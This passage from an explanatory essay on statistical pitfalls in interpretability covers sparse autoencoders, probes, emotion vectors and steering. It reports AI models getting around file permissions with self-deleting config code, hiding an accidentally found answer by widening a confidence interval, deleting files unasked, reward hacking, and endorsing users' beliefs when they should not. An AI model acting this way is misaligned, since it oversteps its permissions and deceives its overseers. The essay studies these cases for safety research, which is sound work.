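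Splitting the prompts leaves less data for each step. If the researcher searches only 50 prompts, the largest chance correlation rises to about 0.55. A latent with a true correlation of 0.4 would have roughly an even chance of beating 16,384 unrelated latents on all 100 prompts, but only about a one-in-ten chance on 50. Interpretability researchers can often avoid this problem by writing another hundred prompts, which is much easier than running another brain scan. They can't if the behavior is rare and they have seen it only a handful of times.

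The two parts also have to be independent. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend assigning whole scanning runs to one part or the other, because measurements within a run share noise. Ten rewordings of the same short story should likewise go in the same part. The second part can serve as a test only once. If the first latent fails and the researcher picks another, the test data have become part of the search.

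*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) splits its 1,200 text sequences three ways, using 60 percent to train the SAE, 20 percent to score latents and 20 percent for the final test. The twelve "most selective" latents its procedure first returned were too rare to experiment on, because their top tokens occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text.

### Adjusting for the search

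A researcher who cannot set any data aside can instead correct for the selection mathematically. Ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable for the candidate with the highest score. In a simulation by Neufeld and colleagues with no real differences between candidates, a nominal 90 percent interval for the winner contained the true value less than 1 percent of the time. Inference conditional on selection corrects this by considering only the data sets in which the same candidate would have won. If the candidates' scores are independent and normal, the researcher compares the winner's score with a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's score.

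This method can use all the data for both steps, but it needs an exact, recorded selection rule. Someone who browsed a list of latents and picked one that looked interesting has no such rule to condition on. The intervals can also be too wide to be useful when the runner-up scores close to the winner, because conditioning on the selection uses up most of the information in the winner's score. A search through thousands of latents will often end in such a near-tie.

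Correcting for multiple tests instead raises the standard of evidence. The Bonferroni method divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive among 16,384 latents to at most 5 percent, it allows each test an error rate of about 0.0003 percent. With 100 prompts, a latent then needs a correlation of about 0.45 to pass, and a latent whose true correlation is 0.4 would pass less than a third of the time.

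A less strict correction limits the share of false positives among the selected latents. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with "knockoffs", synthetic copies of the latents that imitate their correlations with one another but have no link of their own to the behavior. A latent is selected if it predicts the behavior sufficiently better than its copy. With a target of 10 percent false positives, Enkhbayar selected 129 of 512 latents as related to the sentiment of film reviews. The method needs more examples than latents, so Enkhbayar first cut the dictionary from 32,768 latents to the 512 most active, which may have removed rare but important ones.

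Enkhbayar goes too far in calling the other 75 percent noise or spurious correlation, since a latent can have a real but weak relation to sentiment and still miss the threshold. The paper also takes a classifier's 77.4 percent accuracy as a sign that the selected signal is meaningful, but that accuracy was measured on the same sentences used to train the classifier. A fitted classifier will usually do better than chance on its own training data even if its inputs are noise, so this check repeats the mistake that knockoffs are meant to prevent.

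### Fixing the hypothesis in advance

If the researcher names a single latent before seeing the data, there is no search to correct for. The correlation needed on 100 prompts drops from 0.45 to about 0.2, which a latent with a true correlation of 0.4 would almost always exceed. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies this discipline to comparing SAE designs. It registered its measures and main comparisons beforehand, tuned one setting on pilot runs separate from the 13 test runs, and labeled any comparison designed after seeing earlier results as exploratory.

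The drawback is that researchers need a hypothesis first, and for a behavior that nobody planned, they may have no idea which latent to name. Neufeld and colleagues quote the statistician John Tukey's objection to a science that only confirms: "How can an undetected criminal be put on trial?" Researchers can explore one set of prompts freely, then write down the latent and the test it must pass before collecting new prompts.

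### The dead salmon test

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of voxels tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability produces similar false findings, since many of its methods return plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

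Their remedy is to apply the whole method to such networks on purpose. The researcher randomizes the model's weights $B$ times, repeats the analysis on each version and counts the number $k$ of versions that score at least as well as the real model. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

so 20 randomized networks are enough for a result below 0.05, if none of them matches the real one.

The team tried this on BERT, an older language model, with probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Probes at every layer clearly outperformed guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomized versions of BERT. In a test on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the randomized versions. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is present in the representations of individual words and survives a pass through random layers.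 The comparison therefore separates what the trained model has computed from what was already in the text.

This test takes little compute for a probe. An SAE is fitted to one model, so a fair comparison would mean training a new SAE for each randomized network, which takes far more compute. Méloux and colleagues list substitutes that need less, such as randomizing one block of the network or shuffling the labels, but each rules out a different alternative explanation, so researchers have to report which one they used.

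### Latent 17,491

A May 2026 study shows how a result can pass a strict correction for multiple tests and still mislead. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2, a small language model, on 300 sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to", which it should complete with "Anna". It failed on 61. They then compared the activity of 24,576 latents on the failures and the successes, and 146 passed the correction.

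The top one, latent 17,491, was 56 times as active on failures as on successes, and its automatic label was about cryptographic keys. In 45 of the sentences, the object that changed hands was "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of these, or 93.3 percent, compared with 7.5 percent of the rest. The two researchers initially concluded that the word activated a concept from computer security, and that this concept interfered with the task.

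Their later checks did not support this. They ablated the latent on the 45 sentences, which should have restored accuracy if the latent was causing the failures. Accuracy instead fell from 6.7 percent to 4.4 percent, or from three correct answers to two. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi leave open whether the latent is a by-product of the failure, several latents cause it together, or it starts at an earlier layer. A classifier using the model's raw activations also predicted failure as well as one using the top 100 latents, so the prediction did not depend on the SAE.

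They also generated the sentences afresh from five random seeds, including the original one. In each run, between 75 and 93 percent of the "keys" sentences failed, but latent 17,491 ranked first only with the original seed. Three other latents ranked first in the other four runs. This is weaker evidence against the latent than it seems, because the top ten had been nearly tied from the start and the study recorded only the winner for each new seed, so latent 17,491 may have come a close second. Still, if the study had started from any of the other four seeds, it would have had a different headline latent and perhaps a different explanation of the cause.

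The mistake was to treat the latent that best marked the presence of the word "keys" as the reason the model failed. Chance was not the main problem, because the link between the word and the failures was real and reappeared in new sentences. That link also accounted for many of the latents that passed the correction. Without the "keys" sentences, the number that passed fell from 146 to 5, though weaker effects were also harder to detect with only 19 failures left.

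### What fresh data leaves in place

Each measurement of a latent's relation to flattery combines the true relation $\theta$, a systematic error $b$ that comes from the tool or the choice of prompts, and noise $e$. On the old and new prompts, the researcher measures

$$m_{\text{old}} = \theta + b + e_{\text{old}}, \qquad m_{\text{new}} = \theta + b + e_{\text{new}}$$

Splitting the data makes the two noise terms independent, so a lucky $e_{\text{old}}$ no longer helps the latent pass. Conditional inference and correction for multiple tests account for that luck, and fixing the hypothesis in advance keeps luck from affecting which hypothesis is chosen. None of these methods changes $b$, which is the same in both measurements. A randomized network can expose errors that occur even without training, but not those that arise only in a trained model. Méloux and colleagues similarly find that standard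 statistics address estimation errors, but not cases where several incompatible explanations fit equally well.

A latent that responds to any warm praise could therefore pass a Bonferroni correction and fulfill a preregistered prediction about flattery. Collecting 10,000 prompts instead of 100 would cut the noise to a tenth and give a much more precise estimate of $\theta + b$, but the researcher still wouldn't know how much of it was $b$.

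## Errors that fresh data cannot reveal

The source of the systematic error $b$ depends on the tool. In an SAE, much of it comes from the dictionary, the list of latents that training fixes before anyone asks about a particular behavior. The researcher has to describe every new conversation using that list.

### What a dictionary leaves out

Suppose the invented model praises the story because of an internal state that tracks how much effort the user put in. If the dictionary has no latent for effort, the SAE can only approximate that state with other latents or leave it in the reconstruction error. The flattery latent may then be the closest match on the original story and on the next thousand stories, and none of those results will show that the effort latent is missing.

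In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues tested whether smaller SAEs miss information that larger ones capture. They trained SAEs of different sizes on the same activations and added latents from a larger one to a smaller one. If a latent improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had that information. Some latents from the larger SAE did add missing information. But many were combinations of simpler latents, so the larger SAE was not just a more complete list of basic units. A latent for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and fame.

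A dictionary's size also affects how it divides a concept. A small dictionary might have one latent for flattery where a large one has separate latents for flattering writers, employers and musicians. Researchers call this splitting. Someone who searches the large dictionary for the single latent that best matches flattery across all kinds of prompts could miss the concept, because each latent covers only part of it.

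Absorption is harder to notice. A specialized latent activates in place of a more general one, which stays at zero where a researcher would expect it to be active. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a "math" latent that is inactive on algebra because an "algebra" latent is active instead. Training favors absorption because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose a text about algebra adds two perpendicular directions of length one to the activations, $d_m$ for math and $d_a$ for algebra. An SAE with a latent for each would activate both at 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the algebra latent instead points along $(d_m + d_a)/\sqrt{2}$, activating it alone at $\sqrt{2}$ gives the same reconstruction for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$.

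A flattery latent could likewise stay at zero on the short story because a latent for praising fiction has absorbed that case. The researcher would then wrongly rule out flattery. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating an inactive latent as a sign that the information is absent.

Tian and colleagues measured how often latents fail to activate on text that resembles their examples. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated the latent. In an SAE with about a million latents for Google's small model Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 latents had very high interpretability scores. Of these, 82 activated on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Flaws in the new texts probably don't explain these failures. Human raters, who did not know where each text came from, judged 79 percent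 of the texts that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83 percent of the texts that did activate it.

Those 82 latents are only 6 percent of the group. But the team had first discarded 79 percent of the latents it sampled from this SAE, because they activated too rarely or did not activate reliably on shortened versions of their own examples. The failure rate among the discarded latents could be quite different. Latents also became less reliable on average as dictionaries grew, so a researcher who trains a larger SAE to fill the gaps that Leask and colleagues found may get new concepts but also more unreliable latents.

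A latent can also pass the usual tests without reflecting anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and Lamsiyah and colleagues report that in several settings these SAEs had average scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real models. This probably happens for the same reason as with the probes on randomized versions of BERT. A latent can respond to "masterful" and "brilliant" even if the model doesn't understand praise. The latents of trained models may still be meaningful, since the averages can match even if individual latents differ. But a high interpretability score for the label "flattery" is not enough to show that the model learned to represent flattery.

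### When a probe learns the wrong property

The researcher supplies the concept for a probe, so the error comes from the training examples rather than from a missing dictionary entry. If the insincere compliments in the training set contain more superlatives than the sincere ones, a probe can separate the two groups by detecting superlatives. It will do equally well on fresh compliments from the same source, because they have the same imbalance.

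Hewitt and Liang proposed an early safeguard in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict it. Random labels have no pattern, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing them. If it does almost as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the model. This test catches probes that are too powerful for the task. It doesn't catch the probe that detects superlatives, because the activations do contain information about superlatives, and even a very simple probe can find it.

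In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), models had to classify items as entailments or contradictions. On the contradictions, success almost always meant answering "contradiction" and failure meant answering "entailment". A vector calculated from the difference between successes and failures was therefore bound to capture a preference for one answer, whether or not it also captured any reasoning. A vector from a related extraction method had the same flaw and cut accuracy on real entailments to 44.2 percent.

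Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, raised a similar doubt about studies that reported "emotion circuits" in language models. Those studies had used texts with explicit emotion words, so they could not distinguish a response to emotional meaning from a response to a word such as "devastated".

### Emotions or situations in Claude Mythos Preview

The same doubt is at the center of a dispute about why one of Anthropic's models misbehaved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, is a long report on the model's abilities and safety. Among other tools, it uses emotion vectors, which are directions in the model's activations that researchers find with the help of stories. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, explains that the method covers 171 emotions and that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the stories. In simplified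 form, the vector for desperation is the difference between the average activations on stories about desperate characters and on other stories:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{desperate}} - \bar{h}_{\text{other}}$$

Anthropic used these vectors to study destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. The team cut off real coding transcripts just before such an action and had an earlier version of the model continue them. Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering toward "frustration" or "paranoia", or toward traits like "perfectionist" and "cautious", had the opposite effect. Without steering, positive emotion vectors were also more active before destructive actions than in similar transcripts where the model stopped to think.

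Activity along the vectors also changed during tasks that the model kept failing. When the model tried to prove an algebraic inequality that had no proof, activity along the "desperate" vector rose steadily. It fell when the model settled for a trivial case and spiked when the model briefly expressed doubt that this would work. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" activity rose toward the end, as the model confidently presented an incorrect proof. In some other cases, "desperate" activity rose before reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way a task is scored instead of doing the task.

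Anthropic calls such states functional emotions, meaning representations of emotion concepts that influence what the model does. It suspects that positive emotion vectors push the model to act now, while negative ones make it stop and think, as people in a bad mood tend to ruminate. Anthropic does not claim that the model feels anything. It notes that the vectors respond to any character in the text, not just the model, and says only that some undesirable behavior "may be downstream" of negative emotion representations.

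Peiris, an astronomer at the University of Cambridge, replied that the results fit two hypotheses. In the first, which is Anthropic's, something that works like desperation drives the model to extreme measures. In the second, the model represents how many options remain, whether anyone is watching, and whether the damage can be undone, then does what usually comes next in such a situation. Under this second hypothesis, the emotion vectors respond because people describe these situations in emotional language, but the representation of the emotion does not drive the behavior.

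The extraction method would find a vector in either case. Suppose each story contributes a part $E$ to the activations for the character's emotion and a part $S$ for the situation. Then

$$v = (\bar{E}_{\text{desperate}} - \bar{E}_{\text{other}}) + (\bar{S}_{\text{desperate}} - \bar{S}_{\text{other}})$$

Writers tend to put desperate characters in situations with few ways out, so a vector computed from stories about them can combine the model's representation of desperation with its representation of being trapped. If the model had no separate representation of desperation, the researchers would still get a vector, name it "desperate" and see it respond to new stories about desperate people. More stories would only give them a more precise estimate of the same combination.

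Steering doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses because it adds the whole sum to the activations. If the second bracketed term drives reward hacking, adding $v$ makes the model act as if it had run out of options, which looks like an effect of desperation. The experiment shows that something in the vector matters, but its result is about equally likely under either hypothesis.

Peiris thinks the published results already favor the view that the vectors represent situations rather than emotions. "Paranoia" is an emotion and "perfectionist" is a trait, yet steering toward either had the same effect, which could be because both put the model in a context that calls for care. Negative emotions seem to prevent destructive actions but precede reward hacking. Satisfaction with a wrong proof seems odd, since nothing has been achieved, but it would make sense if the "satisfied" vector marks the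 stage of presenting finished work.

These arguments are weaker than Peiris suggests. Frustration and desperation are different emotions, and they affect people differently too. People can also be satisfied with a wrong proof if they believe it is right. Peiris anticipates the reply that different emotions have different effects, and objects that it makes Anthropic's hypothesis hard to refute. But her own hypothesis has the same weakness, since someone can find a suitable situation for any behavior after the fact. The two hypotheses also overlap, because part of what people mean by desperation is having no way out.

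Peiris's better evidence comes from an earlier Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering toward desperation increased reward hacking, but the model's writing showed no sign of desperation. Steering away from calm also increased it, this time with visibly agitated text. If emotions drove both the behavior and the tone of the text, the two should have changed together more closely. However, Peiris later contradicts this account by describing the desperation result as a change in tone without a change in behavior.

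### The proposed cross-check

Peiris also proposes a way to tell the hypotheses apart. The system card reports both emotion vectors and SAE latents for destructive actions, but only emotion vectors for the failed tasks. For two episodes in which the model hid what it had done, the card reports SAE latents but no emotion vectors.

In one of these episodes, the model lacked permission to edit certain files, so it got around this by inserting code into a configuration file and designed the code to remove itself afterwards. In the other, it accidentally came across the answer to its task, submitted it without saying so, and widened the confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic found latents for strategic manipulation active in both cases.

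Peiris mainly proposes running the emotion probes on these two episodes. If the probes stay flat while the concealment latents are strongly active, the model's representation of concealment lies outside the directions they can detect, and a safety monitor based on emotions would miss it. She would also apply the SAE to the failed tasks to see whether latents for reward hacking become active before the "desperate" vector does.

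Another of her checks only requires comparing directions that Anthropic already has. The company reports that a latent for unsafe code is closest to emotion vectors such as "hateful" and "disgusted", with a cosine similarity of 0.13. Two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions would typically have a similarity of around 0.01, so the overlap is probably real. But any one of these vectors accounts for less than 2 percent of the latent's direction (0.13 squared), although all 171 emotion vectors together could account for more. The system card gives no such figures for the concealment latents.

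Flat emotion probes would be an important result for monitoring, but they would not show what drives reward hacking in the failed tasks, where the "desperate" vector is clearly active. Active probes would be weaker evidence for the emotion framing than Peiris expects. She writes that the framing would hold if the probes followed the same pattern as the SAE. But stories about people hiding what they did are full of fear and guilt, so emotion vectors extracted from such stories could respond to concealment even if no emotion were driving the model.

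The SAE results can also be read in two ways. When a bug left the model without a tool for deleting files, it emptied them instead, and a latent labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The latent could represent guilt, or it could respond to any situation where a rule is broken. We can't tell which from the label, because the texts behind the label probably combined guilt with rule-breaking too.

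A more direct test would separate emotion from situation in the stories. Researchers could write about desperate characters who still have plenty of options and calm characters who have none, then extract one vector for the emotion and another for the situation. If only the situation vector changed the rate of reward hacking, that would be strong evidence for Peiris's view of that behavior.

Later publications do not answer the question for Anthropic's models. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, dated June 9, 2026, has sections on emotion probes and on monitoring internal activations, but none devoted to comparing the two on episodes of concealment.

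Experiments on other kinds of models give mixed results. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) tested vectors from emotional images in three models that process both pictures and text. Adding a vector made the model more likely to predict the matching emotion and, on average, less likely to predict the other five. As a control, the study also added random directions of the same length. This is good evidence that an emotion vector can be selective, at least for recognizing emotions. But the vectors may still represent situations rather than emotions, since a picture of a frightened person often shows something frightening.

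*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) found much less selectivity in a speech model. A probe could tell four emotions apart, but the difference vectors for the high-energy emotions were almost as similar to each other as vectors for the same emotion were across speakers. Steering with these vectors pushed the speech toward what they had in common, whichever emotion the researchers requested. It produced the requested emotion only when that emotion's vector was distinct from the others. Removing all of the common part left a direction that had no effect. The model had a word error rate of 24.3 percent even before steering, so the result may not hold for better speech models. But it does show that a vector labeled with one emotion can mostly steer toward something that several emotions share.

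### Language models as labelers and judges

Even with a sound SAE, a language model can introduce the same error into both labeling and scoring. Suppose the model that labels the latents and the model that scores the labels both treat any warm praise as flattery. The first labels a praise latent "flattery", and the second predicts that the latent will be active on a sincere tribute to a great novelist. It is active, so the wrong label gets a high score. Testing on more tributes would repeat the error.

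Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models guessing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

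Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer can mislead models that have nothing else in common. A researcher labeling latents still faces this problem, since "flattery" is a tempting but wrong label for a latent that responds to praise. Kim and colleagues did not study labels for latents, so the rate of agreement there could be higher or lower.

In one test of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked the model 450 questions about its own circumstances and compared the emotion probes' readings with a language model's ratings of the emotions expressed in the answers. The correlations ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for how positive or negative the answer was. Claude had written the stories used to build the probes, and a language model rated the answers, so some of this agreement may come from a shared stereotype of how an emotion sounds in writing.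 In audits of the model's apparent wellbeing, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview itself served as the investigators and scorers. If both score Claude models too leniently, averaging their scores will not remove the bias.

### Recalling the published answer

Knowledge of the reference answer can also influence both steps, naming a cause and confirming it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) studied an automated research agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, that was asked to explain circuits, which are groups of components inside a model that carry out a task together. Most of the components were attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each component, the agent proposed several explanations, designed experiments to test them and revised its view, using about 14 tool calls on average. The reference answers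 came from published analyses of six circuits, and GPT-5 judged which published description each of the agent's explanations matched. By this measure, the agent seemed competitive with human experts.

One of the circuits handles sentences in which GPT-2 has to name the person who receives an object, like those in the study of latent 17,491. When the team asked Claude about this circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed specific heads by layer and number and described their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the findings. For another circuit, Claude did not appear to recognize the published work but guessed a similar algorithm.

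None of this was obvious from the agent's reports. Claude did not mention that it recognized the task, it rarely used the original paper's terms, and its answers were not perfect. New prompts would not have exposed the problem either, because Claude remembered what the heads do and could apply that knowledge to any prompt. To the extent that the agent relied on memory, its agreement with the paper added no evidence beyond the paper's own experiments.

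To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled data into the results it received:

$$(1-\alpha) \cdot \text{original result} + \alpha \cdot \text{scrambled result}$$

Accuracy changed little up to a noise level of about $\alpha = 0.7$ and then fell substantially. If Claude had only been reciting the paper, even completely scrambled results should have made little difference, so memory can't be the whole explanation. The steady accuracy at lower noise could mean that Claude used its memory to fill in what the noise hid, or that the pattern in the data was still visible.

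The published answers were also sometimes wrong. One paper described a head in the small model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When the team tested the head on 150 other texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. Scoring the agent against the paper would penalize it for noticing the discrepancy, just as the hypothetical benchmark penalized the rival tool for correcting the SAE.

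Haklay and colleagues suggest an additional check that needs neither published answers nor a language model as judge. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The team swapped the weights of every pair of heads in a circuit, then scored each proposed grouping from −1 to 1 by whether heads in the same group were more interchangeable than heads in different groups. Across five tasks, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07.

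Claude may remember a published grouping, but the grouping will score well only if the heads are interchangeable. The check doesn't test the descriptions, though, so the agent could correctly find that five heads do the same job and still be wrong about what the job is.

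## Whether steering or ablating the same feature breaks the circle

The researcher can change the model instead of reading the SAE again. They set the flattery latent to zero, have the model write fifty new verdicts on the story, and ask people to score these for flattery without being told which ones came from the edited model. The SAE supplies the direction to remove but has no part in the scoring. If the model doesn't use that direction when it judges a story, the praise should continue and the latent should fail the test.

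The best argument that steering and ablation break the circle is that a latent can fail these tests. It is a good argument, because some latents do fail. When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ablated latent 17,491, GPT-2's accuracy fell slightly instead of recovering. A pass is therefore some evidence, but it doesn't directly show why the model praised the story when nobody was editing its activations, which is what the researcher wants to know.

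### What watching the model cannot reveal

An intervention provides information that observation alone cannot. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, a paper from October 2026, prove this with a short construction. Let $F(h)$ be the model's output as a function of its activations $h$. Natural prompts reveal $F$ only at the activations that those prompts produce. Now take a direction $\zeta$ at right angles to every difference between these activations, and define

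$$G(h) = F(h) + \zeta \cdot (h - h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is any one of the observed activations. The added term is zero at all of them, so $F$ and $G$ fit the observations equally well. But steering by a vector $u$ changes $G$ by $u \cdot \zeta$ more than it changes $F$. Unless $u$ lies entirely within the variation that the prompts produced, some choice of $\zeta$ will give steering an effect of any size and either sign. Correlations, rank tests and probe weights depend only on the observed activations and outputs, so they can't settle what steering will do.

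To measure how much this matters in practice, Guo and colleagues also ablated latents one at a time in four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as naming a country's capital. They compared the change in the answer's log-probability with two predictions, one from the model's gradient and one from a linear probe on the latent's direction. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the sign of the change correctly in 91 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in only 17 to 35 percent.

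The probe did worse than a coin flip partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe uses only the last token, and in three of the four models about three in ten of the selected latents never activate there. The discrepancy is still large enough to matter to anyone who picks latents by correlation. In one example, which the team chose after seeing the main results, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the latent ranked first by a statistical importance score barely changed this probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

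$F$ and $G$ give the same output on every observed prompt but respond differently to steering. The result of steering therefore depends partly on how the model behaves at activations that natural prompts may never produce, and that behavior may have nothing to do with how it produces ordinary replies.

### From an effect to a cause

Suppose the ablation works and the raters find the new verdicts much more sober. To conclude that the flattery latent helped to cause the original praise, the researcher needs four more premises:

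1. Removing some other latent would not have sobered the replies as much.
2. The edit reduced the praise itself and did not just make the model worse at writing.
3. The edited model reached its verdict through computations that it also uses when nobody edits it.
4. The latent was active enough in the original reply to make a difference there.

If ablating a latent changes the reply, that nearly guarantees the premise that the latent was active in the original reply, because setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing. A steering effect does not guarantee this, because the researcher chooses the strength and can strongly activate a latent that was originally inactive. Neither method guarantees the other premises.

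Even if all four hold, they support the direction's causal role but not its label. A direction can combine several things; for example, the emotion vectors may combine an emotion with a situation.

### OpenAI's latent attribution study

OpenAI's *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, December 2025) combines an SAE, attribution and steering, so it is a good case for checking these premises. Earlier OpenAI work compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning, picked the latents whose activity had changed most, and steered with each of them. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that a latent's activity can change a lot without the latent causing the behavior, and that researchers don't always have an earlier model to compare with. Their method selects latents by attribution instead, which needs only the misbehaving model.

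Their first model had learned from fine-tuning to give inaccurate health information, and had then begun to misbehave on unrelated topics too. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each consisting of a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same prompt. For each latent $i$ and each token $t$ of the prompt, they computed

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

$a_t$ is the activation vector at that token, and $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over a wide range of prompts. $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss, which is lower when the model assigns the answer a higher probability. The formula estimates how much the loss would rise if the activation's component along $d_i$ returned to its average value. The two researchers subtracted the aligned answer's attribution from the misaligned answer's, averaged the difference over tokens and pairs, and kept the 100 highest-scoring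 latents of the about two million their SAEs typically have.

They then steered against each of the 100 latents in the misaligned model, to see whether misbehavior would decrease, and toward each one in a separate, aligned model, to see whether misbehavior would appear. GPT-5 graded the new answers. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the two models, and they marked the typical range of effects for random latents. More of the latents chosen by attribution could change the rate of misalignment, in both directions, and their average effect was larger.

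In the second case, which is close to the invented one, a model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 148 pairs of answers, repeated the procedure and got the same pattern.

One latent ranked first by attribution in both cases. It also steered the aligned model toward bad behavior more strongly than any other tested latent, increasing misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent. These are presumably percentage points, since misalignment started at zero. The tokens most closely associated with the latent include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". GPT-5 described the texts that activate it most as political argument and emotionally charged commentary, and the steered model's answers as aggressive and incendiary. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named the latent the "provocative" feature.

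### Which part of the agreement was built in

Attribution picked the latents and steering confirmed many of them, but the two methods had to agree to some extent. Both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, so they share the activations $a_t$. If $g'_t$ is the gradient for the aligned answer, the difference in attribution at each token is a product of two factors:

$$\underbrace{-(g_t - g'_t) \cdot d_i}_{\text{sensitivity}} \;\times\; \underbrace{(a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i}_{\text{natural activity}}$$

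The sensitivity is how much a small push along $d_i$ favors the misaligned answer over the aligned one. Steering at that token with a small strength $\varepsilon$ therefore shifts the balance between the two answers by about $\varepsilon$ times the sensitivity. So if a latent has a high attribution score because it was more active than average, gentle steering along it must favor the misaligned answers, whatever the latent represents.

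In Guo and colleagues' experiments, this agreement was very close. They steered by a quarter of a standard deviation, which typically changed the probability of the answer by less than a tenth of a percent. Attribution correctly predicted the sign of the effect for all 380 latent-task pairs, and the median ratio of the actual effect to the predicted one was between 1.000 and 1.001. This is a useful check on the code, but a latent that played no part in the model's natural behavior would have passed it too.

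Steering with larger steps is a real test of attribution. When Guo and colleagues added five times a latent's highest natural activity, attribution was wrong by more than half its own value for 65 to 74 percent of the latents selected by the importance score. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a companion study from the same month, also used large steps, steering at every token with a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of the model's activations.

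Dupre la Tour and Mossing also had the steered models write new answers, whereas attribution had considered only existing ones. A steered model could have written nonsense, or avoided the old wording and remained just as harmful. When they steered toward misalignment, they also used a different model from the one whose gradients had selected the latents. The formula did not guarantee that steering would work under these conditions, so this part of the agreement is good evidence that the directions can push a model toward or away from misalignment.

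It is weaker evidence about which latents caused the original answers. Suppose three latents have the following values, and the model responds linearly.

| Latent | Sensitivity | Natural activity | Attribution | Effect of steering at strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 8 |
| **B** | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **C** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

A and B contributed equally to the original answer, although steering makes A look four times as important. C contributed nothing, although it has the largest steering effect. Dupre la Tour and Mossing make the same distinction when they prefer attribution to the gradient alone, because the gradient finds latents that *could* cause an answer, while attribution estimates which ones did. But steering at a fixed strength tests only how sensitive the answer is to each latent. To test the attribution directly, they would have to return each latent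 to its average value and count the misaligned answers that remain.

The comparison with latents chosen by activity has the same limitation. The two researchers evaluated the latents by steering, which favored attribution because attribution includes the sensitivity that steering measures. They themselves call the result unsurprising.

Both figures for the provocative latent come from steering *toward* bad behavior, so they don't show how much of the misaligned models' behavior depended on it. The latent is unlikely to have ranked first on both lists by chance, given how many latents were compared. The two behaviors may share a cause, or the latent may strongly influence any extreme or heated text, so that turning it up makes almost any model behave badly. Ablating it in each misaligned model would help distinguish these explanations, because in the second case much of the bad behavior might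 continue without it.

The companion study shows that a latent can be better at fixing a behavior than at producing it. OpenAI examined latents whose activity fell after fine-tuning on bad advice. Restoring one of them, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" latent, brought misalignment below 1 percent in every misaligned model while keeping the answers coherent. Yet many of the latents that best repaired the misaligned models did little to misalign the original model when OpenAI suppressed them. OpenAI concludes that these latents protect against misalignment but do not drive it. Someone who tested only the repair could easily have concluded that losing any one of them was enough to cause the misalignment.

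### The subspace illusion

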